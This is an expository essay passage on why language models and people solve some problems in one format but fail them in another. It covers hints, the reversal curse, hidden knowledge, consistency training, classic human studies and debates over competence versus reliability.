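Naming the problem barely helps, but mentioning the cleaning raises the success rate by 55 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13. If most of the failed replies at rung 1 promise the jobs for 11:00, that would confirm that the model added up the three jobs but left out the cleaning, which makes 11:15 look safe. The four or five failures that remain at rungs 2 to 4 disappear once the model is given the finishing time, so they are probably arithmetic errors, and a calculator would be the next thing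 to try.

Rung 2 still combines two kinds of help, because it tells the model both that cleaning matters and where to read about it. A tester could separate them by giving the model only the manual's page on cleaning, without comment. If that alone produced 15 good replies, the model's trouble was finding the page in a long document.

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) uses five levels of hints, from abstract concepts to specific steps, to help a model solve problems it consistently fails. It treats the level that produces a correct answer as the minimum help required. That rule is risky for diagnosis if the tester makes only one attempt per level. With six levels, a model with a 30% chance of success regardless of the hint would succeed at least once 88% of the time, and the level where it succeeded would not show how much help it needed.

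A longer hint can also make a model fail a problem it solved with a shorter one. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), where the hints were successively longer portions of a worked line of reasoning, this happened on 68 to 75% of problems. The paper attributes the failures to distracting material in the extra text, though chance could account for some of them.

*Beyond Memorization* (2026) gave models staged hints for problems about automata, simple abstract machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. One hint was usually enough to fix failures on the easy problems. Many of the hard problems stayed unsolved even after all the hints, particularly for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that these models had trouble building a whole machine correctly even with guidance.

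### Extra demands on small models

Developmental psychologists use the term *task demands* for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They stress that reducing these demands differs from simply making a test easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic question harder, whereas putting the same numbers in a story changes the demands around the arithmetic.

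One of their comparisons tested grammar. In the demanding version, the researchers gave the model "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and asked which was more grammatical. In the lighter version, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between fixed answers.

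Models generally did better on the lighter versions, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas. The gap also appeared during the training of a single model, OLMo 7B, which did well on the lighter versions earlier than on the demanding ones. Small models may therefore fail some items because of the format even though they have the ability being tested.

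The evidence is strongest for grammar and word prediction. On the reasoning problems, lucky guesses between the fixed options could account for some of the gap. The exception to the pattern was a set of trick questions. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models gave the tempting answers a much higher probability than the right ones. Small models gave the right answers a slightly higher probability than the tempting ones, but they gave strange answers a much higher probability than either, so choosing correctly between the two was little evidence that they had solved the problem.

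All of these were older models that had not been trained to follow instructions. In the 2026 comparison of choosing letters with scoring continuations, models scored higher on some tests when choosing letters, so a question put in words is not always the harder format.

### The reversal curse

Uneven exposure in training is hard to study in a finished model, because researchers rarely know what text it was trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *The Reversal Curse* by inventing the facts. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about fictitious people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 rewordings of each. The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in the training order, but only 0.1% of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description. For facts learned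 with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the training order and 0.0% in reverse, where the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

These models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the statement was in the prompt. They failed because training on a fact in one order had not made it available in the other.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts for 33%. This is a transfer rate, since the pairs came from GPT-4's own correct answers. The two questions are strictly different items because they have different answers, but they rest on the same fact. Unequal exposure is the likely explanation, as texts about Tom Cruise that mention his mother outnumber texts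 about her that mention him, but this can't be checked directly because GPT-4's training data are not public. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions out of concern for privacy.

Later work found remedies. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept whole, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested training in which the model fills in hidden parts of a sentence. With this training, accuracy on reversed questions about the fictitious celebrities was 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for the more recent Gemma-3 4B, compared with near zero after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 0% when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. This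 is close to the ideal test for uneven exposure, since leaving out one kind of practice removed the whole benefit.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked inside the models and found little connection between a fact and its reverse. For Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that training probably stored the fact twice, once for each direction, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection. If they are right, correcting one direction later might leave the other wrong.

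The effect is now much smaller for facts from Wikipedia, which may appear in training data in both directions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. A direct question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reasoning cut the difference from 9 points to 2.

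With answer options, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse on reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had learned the association in both directions but failed to recall it in one. However, a model given "Oasis" as an option can check where Oasis first played, which uses the direction it learned. It could therefore answer correctly with options even if it had stored the fact in only one direction.

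### Answers a model holds but does not produce

Other studies look for knowledge that never appears in a model's replies. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a classifier on Mistral-7B's internal activity to choose among answers the model had generated. The classifier chose correctly on 71% of trivia questions, compared with 63% for the model's normal replies, and on 70% of mathematics problems, compared with 55%.

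*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines such hidden knowledge more exactly. For a given question, a scoring method's *K* is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which it ranks the right answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some scoring method based on its internal activity has a clearly higher average *K* than every method based on its output probabilities.

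One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by output probability got three pairs right (*K* = 0.375), asking the model whether each answer was true got five, and the classifier got all eight.

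Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal score exceeded the best external one by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the sampled answers, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, which would have counted as failures based on the 1,000 samples alone.

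This does not mean that a model reliably represents what is true even when its answers are inconsistent. The classifier is given the candidate answers, as in a multiple-choice test, and choosing an answer is easier than recalling it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also found that the internal signals for true and false statements deteriorate when a statement's presentation changes superficially, even for models that usually answer the standard version correctly. Some of the format dependence may therefore lie in the knowledge itself.

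Calderon and colleagues extended this question to leading models, whose internal activity outsiders can't inspect. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it in at least one of two tasks when given the Wikipedia passage that preceded it, and as *known* if the model answered all four of their questions about it, two direct and two reverse. They collected eight replies to each task or question, and the model passed if more than half of the gradable ones were right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% without reasoning and 11 to 12% with it.

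Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A model that passed each task independently with probability 0.9 would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time but all four of four only 66% of the time, even if the tasks were equally difficult. The better evidence is that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with at most about 20% of those that were not encoded.

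A very small hint has a similar effect. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave Llama models the first token (a word or part of one) of an answer they had missed. The 8-billion-parameter version then completed the answer in 60% of the cases it could also solve by reasoning, and in 27% of the rest. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 61% and 34%. The first few letters of a name also make it easier to guess, which may explain some of the correct completions in both groups.

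### Items near the edge of ability

The model solves some items in one format but not another only because it solves them unreliably in every format. As with reruns, results change most often on items that the model solves about half the time.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found that inconsistency correlated with difficulty on 1,000 competition mathematics problems. They posed each problem in seven altered versions, including a rewording, a dialogue and a Chinese translation, and measured inconsistency as the share of the 21 pairs of answers that disagreed. They measured difficulty as the share of other models that got the problem wrong. The correlation was 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on the other. It was still 0.55 and 0.42 among problems that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so when a correct answer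 changes with the wording, the problem is often hard.

For example, Qwen3-8B correctly chose E for an equation with complex numbers that three quarters of the models in the study got wrong. On the seven altered versions, it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no readable answer twice. Only 4 of the 21 pairs of answers to these versions agreed. Unreadable replies count as disagreements, so this measure partly reflects problems with the reply rather than the mathematics.

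Answers can also disagree without changing the solved set. On a problem far beyond its ability, a model may give seven different wrong answers and fail every version. Conversely, given √(*x* + 2) = 2 and asked for (*x* + 2)², Qwen3-8B missed the original question but answered all seven altered versions correctly, so the measure shows perfect consistency even though the result changed.

Matching items by their success rate would help separate the effects of difficulty from those of format. If a model solves an item in 20 out of 20 free-answer runs but regularly fails it as multiple choice, something about the multiple-choice format must be causing the failures, because the item is well within the model's ability.

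### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues, who reported ChatGPT denying that 7 + 8 = 15, also tried to remove such contradictions through training. Their 2023 method, *consistency fine-tuning*, needs no answer key. The researchers have a model answer questions and judge its own answers. They discard every pair in which the answer and verdict conflict, train the model on the rest, and repeat the process with the improved model.

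Over three rounds, the average consistency of Alpaca-30B on six tasks rose from 65.1% to 94.1%. The gain came from filtering the pairs, since training on all of them left consistency at 63.4%. The average answer-quality score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 after two rounds, then fell to 0.74 after the third, mostly because of the puzzles about changing one number in an equation to reach a new total.

| Equation puzzles | Consistency | Answers right | Verdicts right |
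|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| After round 1 | 82.4% | 63.1% | 96.5% |
| After round 2 | 96.9% | 62.5% | 95.2% |
| After round 3 | 97.0% | 47.5% | 96.3% |

The prompt asked for a deliberately wrong answer on half of these puzzles, which is easy to give and recognise. With an accurate checker, consistency should therefore be about halfway between the share of right answers and 100%. That predicts 72% before training and 82% after round 1, close to the actual figures, but 81% and 74% for rounds 2 and 3, well below the 97% observed.

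So the model came to approve many answers that the researchers marked wrong. It may have accepted false sums, or it may have changed two numbers instead of one, producing a true equation that broke the puzzle's rules. The second explanation would fit the high verdict scores better, because the checking prompt was only about whether the sum was correct. In either case, the last two rounds made the model more consistent but no better at the puzzle.

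### How to detect consistent mistakes

Training can make a model consistently wrong across formats, which will improve some measures of nesting.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 50 | 48 |
| Right in A only | 15 | 2 |
| Right in B only | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong in both, same answer | 10 | 44 |
| Wrong in both, different answers | 15 | 4 |

Agreement between the answers rises from 60% to 92%. The transfer rate from A to B rises from 77% to 96%, and violations fall whichever format is assumed to be harder. But accuracy falls from 65% to 50% in A and from 60% to 50% in B.

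Accuracy in each format and the share of *all* items solved in both reveal the problem, because neither has gone up. The extra agreement came from identical wrong answers, as their row in the table shows. A study can miss this if it reports only agreement, or only a ratio whose denominator is the number of items solved.

### Training on several formats

Liu and colleagues do report these figures for their four formats. They trained copies of GLM4-9B on the same items in different mixtures of formats. Each item had three wordings per format, so it supplied three questions in multiple choice alone and twelve in all four formats. One copy was trained on every item in all four formats. Two others were trained on only 30% of the items in all four formats. For one, these items were chosen at random, and for the other, they were the items on which the untrained model's results varied most between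 formats. A control copy was trained only on multiple choice, with questions repeated until it had as much training as the 30% copies.

| Training | Amount of training | Solved in all four | Solved in at least one | Fill-in-the-blank successes also solved in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.1% | 76.7% | 49% |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 12.1% | 81.6% | 53% |
| 30% of items, random | 1.9 | 17.0% | 90.4% | 61% |
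| 30% of items, targeted | 1.9 | 17.8% | 90.2% | 62% |
| All items in all formats | 4.0 | 19.6% | 92.2% | 60% |

(The amounts are multiples of a plain multiple-choice training set, and the last column follows from the published scores.)

Full training raised all-format success from 12.1% to 19.6%, while the control, which got extra multiple-choice practice, stayed at 12.1%. These two copies differ in the amount of training as well as the formats, so it is fairer to compare the control with the 30% copies, which had the same amount of training. They reached 17.0% and 17.8%, so practice in several formats clearly helped. The fully trained model's accuracy rose in all four formats, so it had not become consistently wrong. The control improved at multiple choice, from 47.7% to 53.2%, and got slightly worse at filling in blanks.

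However, the solved sets did not become much more nested. The share of items that the model solved as fill-in-the-blank, the hardest format, but failed in at least one other format was 12.7% before training and 12.9% after full training. The share it failed as true/false, the easiest format, but solved in at least one other format went from 14.1% to 14.8%. The model did solve more items in every format after training, and a larger share of its fill-in-the-blank successes carried over to the other formats.

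A small amount of the new material produced much of the gain. Presenting a random 10% of training items in all four formats raised the share of test items solved in at least one format from 76.7% to 90.7%. This suggests that the model was mostly learning how to answer the unfamiliar formats, since so few extra questions are unlikely to have taught it the facts for thousands of test items. It may also have learned the style of the test, because the same four language models wrote the training and test questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside collection of reasoning tasks, full training added 0.9 points on multiple choice, 1.2 on free answers and 0.1 on true/false.

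Novikova and colleagues argued in 2025 that methods for improving consistency mostly address the symptoms of inconsistency rather than its causes. The steady number of violations fits this view, as does Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models trained to answer reversed questions store each direction separately.

Using a larger model did more than training a small one. Without this training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of items in all four formats, compared with 19.6% for the fully trained 9-billion-parameter model. Full training raised the larger model to 31.1%, a smaller gain in relative terms. In the Llama family, full training doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's all-format score from 6.7% to 13.4%, still below the 15.3% that the 70-billion-parameter model scored without this training. Yet the small model now solved 90.1% of items in at least one format, against 74.0% for the large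 one. It almost certainly did not know more than a model nearly nine times its size. Lucky true/false guesses count towards this score, so a model can raise it just by getting better at answering in the required form.

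## Do people solve the same problems in every format?

Psychologists and education researchers gave people matched problems in different formats long before anyone did so with language models, and people often did well in one format and badly in another. But some arguments about models depend on the assumption that a person who can solve the harder version of a problem can also solve the easier one. West and colleagues, for example, assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing, and the keystone argument depends on people misunderstanding a concept in only a few regular ways.

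### Sums at the market

*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets and in the markets of Recife, Brazil. An interviewer posed as a customer and asked what various purchases would cost. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test built from those questions, some as word problems and others as bare sums. The children got 98.2% of the 63 market questions right, 73.7% of the word problems and 36.8% of the bare sums.

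They had missed so few market questions that they must have already solved a version of nearly every sum they failed on the formal test. The test always came second, so any benefit from practice should have raised their test scores.

The children used different methods in the two settings. At the market they calculated in their heads, usually multiplying by repeated addition. One boy priced ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting with three for 105, adding three more to reach 210, and then adding four more to reach 350. On the formal test they tried to follow the written procedures taught at school, and often confused the steps for addition with those for multiplication.

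Five children is a small sample, but *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) found the same thing among 1,436 children working in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. In Kolkata, undercover buyers asked 201 children for unusual quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram plus 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. In each of three purchases, at least 95% of the children calculated the bill correctly within two tries. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a written school test.

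Schoolchildren who had never sold anything showed the opposite pattern. In Delhi, 56% of them passed the written division test, compared with 15% of the market children. In a pretend market, where the schoolchildren had paper and unlimited time, they got 51% to 69% of the bills right. The market children got 96% to 99% right in real sales, without writing anything down.

These gaps overstate the effect of format, because a vegetable bill and a long division are different problems. In a tighter comparison, Banerjee and colleagues gave both groups spoken addition and multiplication problems that used the same numbers, either bare or in a concrete situation. Market children got 72% of the concrete versions and 64% of the bare ones right, while schoolchildren got 73% and 78%. Format still mattered, in opposite directions for the two groups, but by 5 to 8 percentage points instead of 60.

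Stress doesn't seem to explain why the market children struggled with school arithmetic. Encouraging them or starting with market problems lowered the stress they reported but did not improve their subtraction. Hints to picture a problem as a sale or to round the numbers made no measurable difference either.

Banerjee and colleagues also cite an Indian survey that tested the same children on abstract and applied problems. Of those who could solve an abstract division problem, 65% could work out how many water-purifying tablets a large pot needs when told the number for a smaller one.

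### Stories and equations

Most of the 67 high school mathematics teachers in one survey expected algebra students to find story problems harder than the matching equations. Their reasoning resembles the usual case for nesting, since a student who has to turn the story into an equation must then solve that equation too.

Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, tested this on 76 students at one American high school and then on 171 students at three. They wrote each problem as a story, as a description in words without a story, and as an equation. About half the problems asked for the result of a calculation, and the rest, like the one below, asked for the starting number.

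| Format | Example | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A waiter works 6 hours, gets $66 in tips and earns $81.90 in all. What is his hourly wage? | 66% | 70% |
| Words only | A number times 6, plus 66, gives 81.9. What is the number? | 62% | 61% |
| Equation | *x* × 6 + 66 = 81.90 | 43% | 42% |

The students did much worse on equations than on stories, the opposite of what the teachers expected. Each student solved eight problems and never saw the same numbers twice, so the study compares groups and can't show whether any one student solved a story but failed its equation. But if the same students had attempted both versions with these average scores, they would have solved the story and failed the equation in at least 23% to 28% of cases.

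One reason for the gap is that students seldom turned the stories into equations. When the starting number was missing, they worked backwards from the total (81.90 minus 66, divided by 6) on half of the stories but on only 13% of the equations. Working backwards succeeded 69% of the time, and manipulating symbols 51%. Students may have saved each method for problems that suited it, so these success rates don't prove that one method is better. Many students also seemed unable to read the equations at all. Students left 26% of the equations blank, compared with 8% of the problems in words.

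Stories helped more when the numbers had decimals. Students adding $66 and 90 cents in a story usually kept dollars and cents apart, but in a bare sum they sometimes misaligned the digits. FORRT's online record of replications lists one later study for *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, which also found that students did better with text.

Koedinger and Nathan distinguish between differences in difficulty that follow from the task itself and those that depend on experience. Finding a missing starting number requires everything that finding a missing result requires, plus reversing the steps, so within one format it should be at least as hard. Neither stories nor equations have to be harder, because reading a story takes English and reading an equation takes algebraic notation. The format can also matter more than having to reverse the steps. In the two studies, students solved 59% and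 60% of the stories with a missing starting number, but only 51% and 56% of the equations with a missing result.

Experience can also reverse the order. In an older experiment that Koedinger and Nathan describe, first graders all solved 6 − 2, but only 27% could say how many fewer marbles John has than Mary if he has two and she has six. College students in another study made few errors in either format, 7% on word problems and 4% on equations. Rewording alone can greatly change how many small children solve a problem. When shown five birds and three worms, 17% of nursery school children could say how many more birds than worms there were, but 83% could say how many birds would not get a worm.

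A language model was trained on a very different mix of prose and symbols than an American ninth grader has read, so there is no reason to expect the same formats to be harder for both, or to treat a mismatch as a sign of a special defect.

### Risks as percentages or as counts

The best-known format effect in adults concerns Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, stated the same medical facts in two ways. In percentages, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is then

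(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

In counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 8/(8 + 95), which is the same 7.8% with far less arithmetic. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so nobody has to multiply by the 1% again. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that two statements can be mathematically equivalent and still call for different calculations.

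They collected several thousand solutions and classed one as Bayesian only if the number was right apart from rounding and the written working showed a Bayesian calculation or an accepted shortcut. According to a later review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, 48% of answers were correct when the problems gave counts and 22% when they gave probabilities.

Other studies find a gap in the same direction, but its size varies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students averaged 45% correct with counts and 7% with probabilities over four tasks, and on the first task the gap was 59% to 1%. A meta-analysis cited in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) puts the averages at 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities. *Explaining success in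 Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) still lists this change of format among the most thoroughly tested ways to improve such reasoning. With gaps of 20, 26 and 38 points, there is no single human figure to compare a model with.

None of these averages shows a nesting violation, because everyone who solved the problem with probabilities might also have solved it with counts. We would expect that pattern from the arithmetic.

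Weber and colleagues asked why three quarters of people fail even with counts. Participants' written working showed that many had converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder. The researchers suggest that years of school statistics had ingrained this habit. A classic experiment with water jars shows how quickly such a habit can form. After five puzzles that needed a complicated method, most people kept using it on puzzles with a much simpler solution, and many failed a puzzle that only the simpler method could solve.

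### Similar exam scores, different mistakes

People can also get similar scores in two formats while making different kinds of mistakes. Birenbaum and Tatsuoka (1987), in *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats*, gave 285 eighth graders a 38-question test on adding fractions. Of these, 148 wrote their own answers, and the other 137 chose from options based on common mistakes in a pilot test. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

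Birenbaum and Tatsuoka then looked for a faulty rule behind each student's pattern of right and wrong answers. For instance, a student who adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately gets 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 and should make the same mistake on similar questions. They could explain 84.5% of the patterns in the written-answer group but only about 64% in the multiple-choice group. The multiple-choice students also made more types of error, even though their options represented only 20 types and the written answers contained 69.

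The likely explanation is that students who were given answer options put less effort into applying their own rule and more into judging those options. GPT-4o did something similar on the bedding question. The students' mistakes were also noticeably more regular in one format than in the other, which matters for the keystone argument.

The two groups were made up of different students, so the study cannot show whether the same student would solve a question in one format and miss it in the other. Correlating people's total scores in two formats would not show this either. Suppose five students each take a 100-question test in both formats and score 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 both times. The correlation is perfect, but the student who scored 60 could have solved as few as 20 of the questions in both formats.

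The same is true in less extreme cases. Suppose students' chances of solving any given question range evenly from 30% to 90%, and the questions a student solves in one format have no bearing on which they solve in the other. Total scores on 100 questions would still correlate at about 0.93, because stronger students tend to score higher in both formats, but the average student would solve 42% of the questions in only one format. If the students' chances ranged only from 55% to 65%, the correlation would drop to 0.26, while the share of questions solved in only one format would rise to 48%.

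Such a correlation therefore depends heavily on how much the test-takers differ in ability. Likewise, if a study includes very small and very large models, their scores in two formats will probably correlate strongly whether or not each model solves the same items in both.

According to *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, arithmetic skills such as calculation, estimation and solving word problems usually correlate highly across people. But individuals can be much better at one than another, in either direction, and the skills do not seem to form a clear hierarchy.

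### People and models on the same puzzles

People depend on format too, so format dependence alone does not distinguish a model from them. The size or pattern of the effect might, but only if people and models attempt the same items in the same formats. For example, the algebra students' gap of 28 points is not comparable to o3's much larger drop when grid puzzles changed from digits to images. The people in that puzzle study saw only images, so nobody knows how much a switch to digits would have lowered their scores.

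*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. The researchers gave 270 puzzles, including mazes, sudokus and sums, to 521 people in the United States and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which attempted each puzzle 100 times. Every puzzle had three to eight correct answers, and the researchers compared which answers people and models chose.

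Some versions changed the puzzle's presentation but not its solutions. Highlighting some cells or mirroring the board strongly shifted the models' choices. People were less affected than the models by highlighting, but more affected by the puzzle they had just solved. This second effect resembles the one in the water jars, although here the previous puzzle changed which right answer people gave, not whether they found one.

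The study analyzes only correct answers, so a model that switched from one valid sudoku entry to another had still solved the puzzle. This limits what the study can show about which problems a model solves in each format.

The human results also combine many people, whereas each model's results come from repeated runs of one system. Suppose half the participants search a board from the left and half from the right. Mirroring the board could change every participant's answer but leave the totals the same. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same sudoku answer every time, so any change in its preference would be obvious in its totals. Individual people may therefore be more sensitive to presentation than the comparison suggests.

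The study also found that different kinds of puzzle were relatively hard for people and for models, with difficulty measured by response time for people and length of reasoning for models. Arithmetic puzzles in which four numbers must make 24 were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for all three models, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. Within each kind, puzzles that took people longer also tended to require longer reasoning from models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72.

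A full comparison would test people and models on every item in every format. This is harder with people because they remember earlier answers. Someone who has just worked out that the print shop finishes at 11:20 already knows the answer to the multiple-choice version, whereas a model can start a new conversation each time. Koedinger and Nathan avoided this problem by giving each student different numbers in each format and rotating the versions across students. If models took the same set of test forms, their average format gaps could be compared directly with the students'.

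## Does format dependence show that a model cannot reason reliably?

People also fail problems in one format that they solve in another, so format dependence alone can't show that a model doesn't reason. Researchers who draw conclusions from it take one of three positions. The *transfer view*, as we can call it, is that a model doesn't really grasp a problem if its success doesn't carry over to another format. The *competence view* is that a failure counts against an ability only if the extra demands of the format didn't cause it. Researchers who take the *behavioural view* set hidden abilities aside and ask how well a model does across the formats its users will meet.

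### The transfer view

Someone who knows how to work out a press schedule can do it with or without a list of options. If a model finds 11:20 only when 11:20 is on the list, it was probably relying on the list. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly argue, in their keystone argument, that when a model defines a concept correctly but misuses it, the misuse suggests that the definition was poor evidence of understanding.

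Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute about letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then tried a version with a shuffled alphabet, where the solver must find the letter two places after O in the new order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they had no general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which these models did badly without a Python interpreter. If so, the models may have understood the analogy but miscounted the positions.

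Both sides agree that an ability has to be general. Millière and Rathkopf, who defend the competence view, say that a model with a table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a new sum. They disagree with defenders of the transfer view about how much a failure to transfer proves.

The transfer view is hard to defend when applied to people. Most of the market children in Kolkata failed written division, but it would be odd to conclude that they had no grasp of arithmetic. A defender can reasonably reply that the children lacked a method that also works on paper, and that a model's grasp may be narrow in the same way. But a defender who says this has given up the original claim, because a narrow grasp is still a grasp. The remaining question is how narrow it is.

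### The competence view

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines the distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies seem to know that things fall, even though they drop their favourite toys. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, they stared longer at those objects, as if surprised. Their poor motor control seems to have hidden what they knew.

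In one of Firestone's examples, an image classifier that could only choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, so the mistake may be less bizarre than it looks.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They use the term *auxiliary factor* for anything that causes a failure but isn't part of the ability being tested. The extra task demands that Hu and Frank studied in small models are one example.

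Another is too little computation. Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering, had to complete a sentence about lamps made from glow sticks in jars. The speaker had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe how one mechanism in a model can interfere with another. Small models trained on modular addition (sums that wrap round, as on a clock face) can learn a general method and still get new sums wrong, because memorised answers interfere with it until later training removes them.

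Unequal test conditions can make people look better than models. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

A critic can object that the competence view makes it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, because a defender can always call the cause of a failure auxiliary. Firestone replies that fair testing can sometimes confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired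 the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability. Similarly, nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone could find no unfair constraint that explained their poor performance.

This answer works only if the tester decides in advance which ability the test measures. A tester who decides after seeing the results can excuse almost any failure by blaming it on an auxiliary demand. In the print-shop inbox example, noticing that the courier will come too early is an auxiliary demand if the test measures arithmetic, but a large part of the ability if it measures office work.

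The same rules should apply to people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why we should count models' slips against their competence but not people's. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The distinction between competence and performance also protects against overrating models, since a model can succeed for the wrong reasons. In its summary of the debate, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing or failing a single test does not settle whether a model has a capacity.

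### The behavioural view

If the model's answer wrongly leads the print shop's customer to think a courier at 11:15 is fine, she has the same problem whether or not the model could have done the calculation in another format.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability by how agents behave under ordinary variation and faults. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times unchanged, then with five rewordings, simulated tool failures and changes to the format of the tools' data. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose considerably. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many were sensitive to how the instructions were worded.

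Their measure of consistency between runs is closely related to the one-way rerun loss. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*).

Since the rerun loss is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), consistency is one minus four times the loss. A loss of 5% gives a consistency of 0.80.

Their measure of robustness to rewording is less useful for studying solved sets. It divides the average accuracy on reworded tasks by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1, so gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

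Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They reply that this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and current models are not that accurate on realistic tasks. Below that level, two models can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks on each run. A company can avoid using the first model for the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second.

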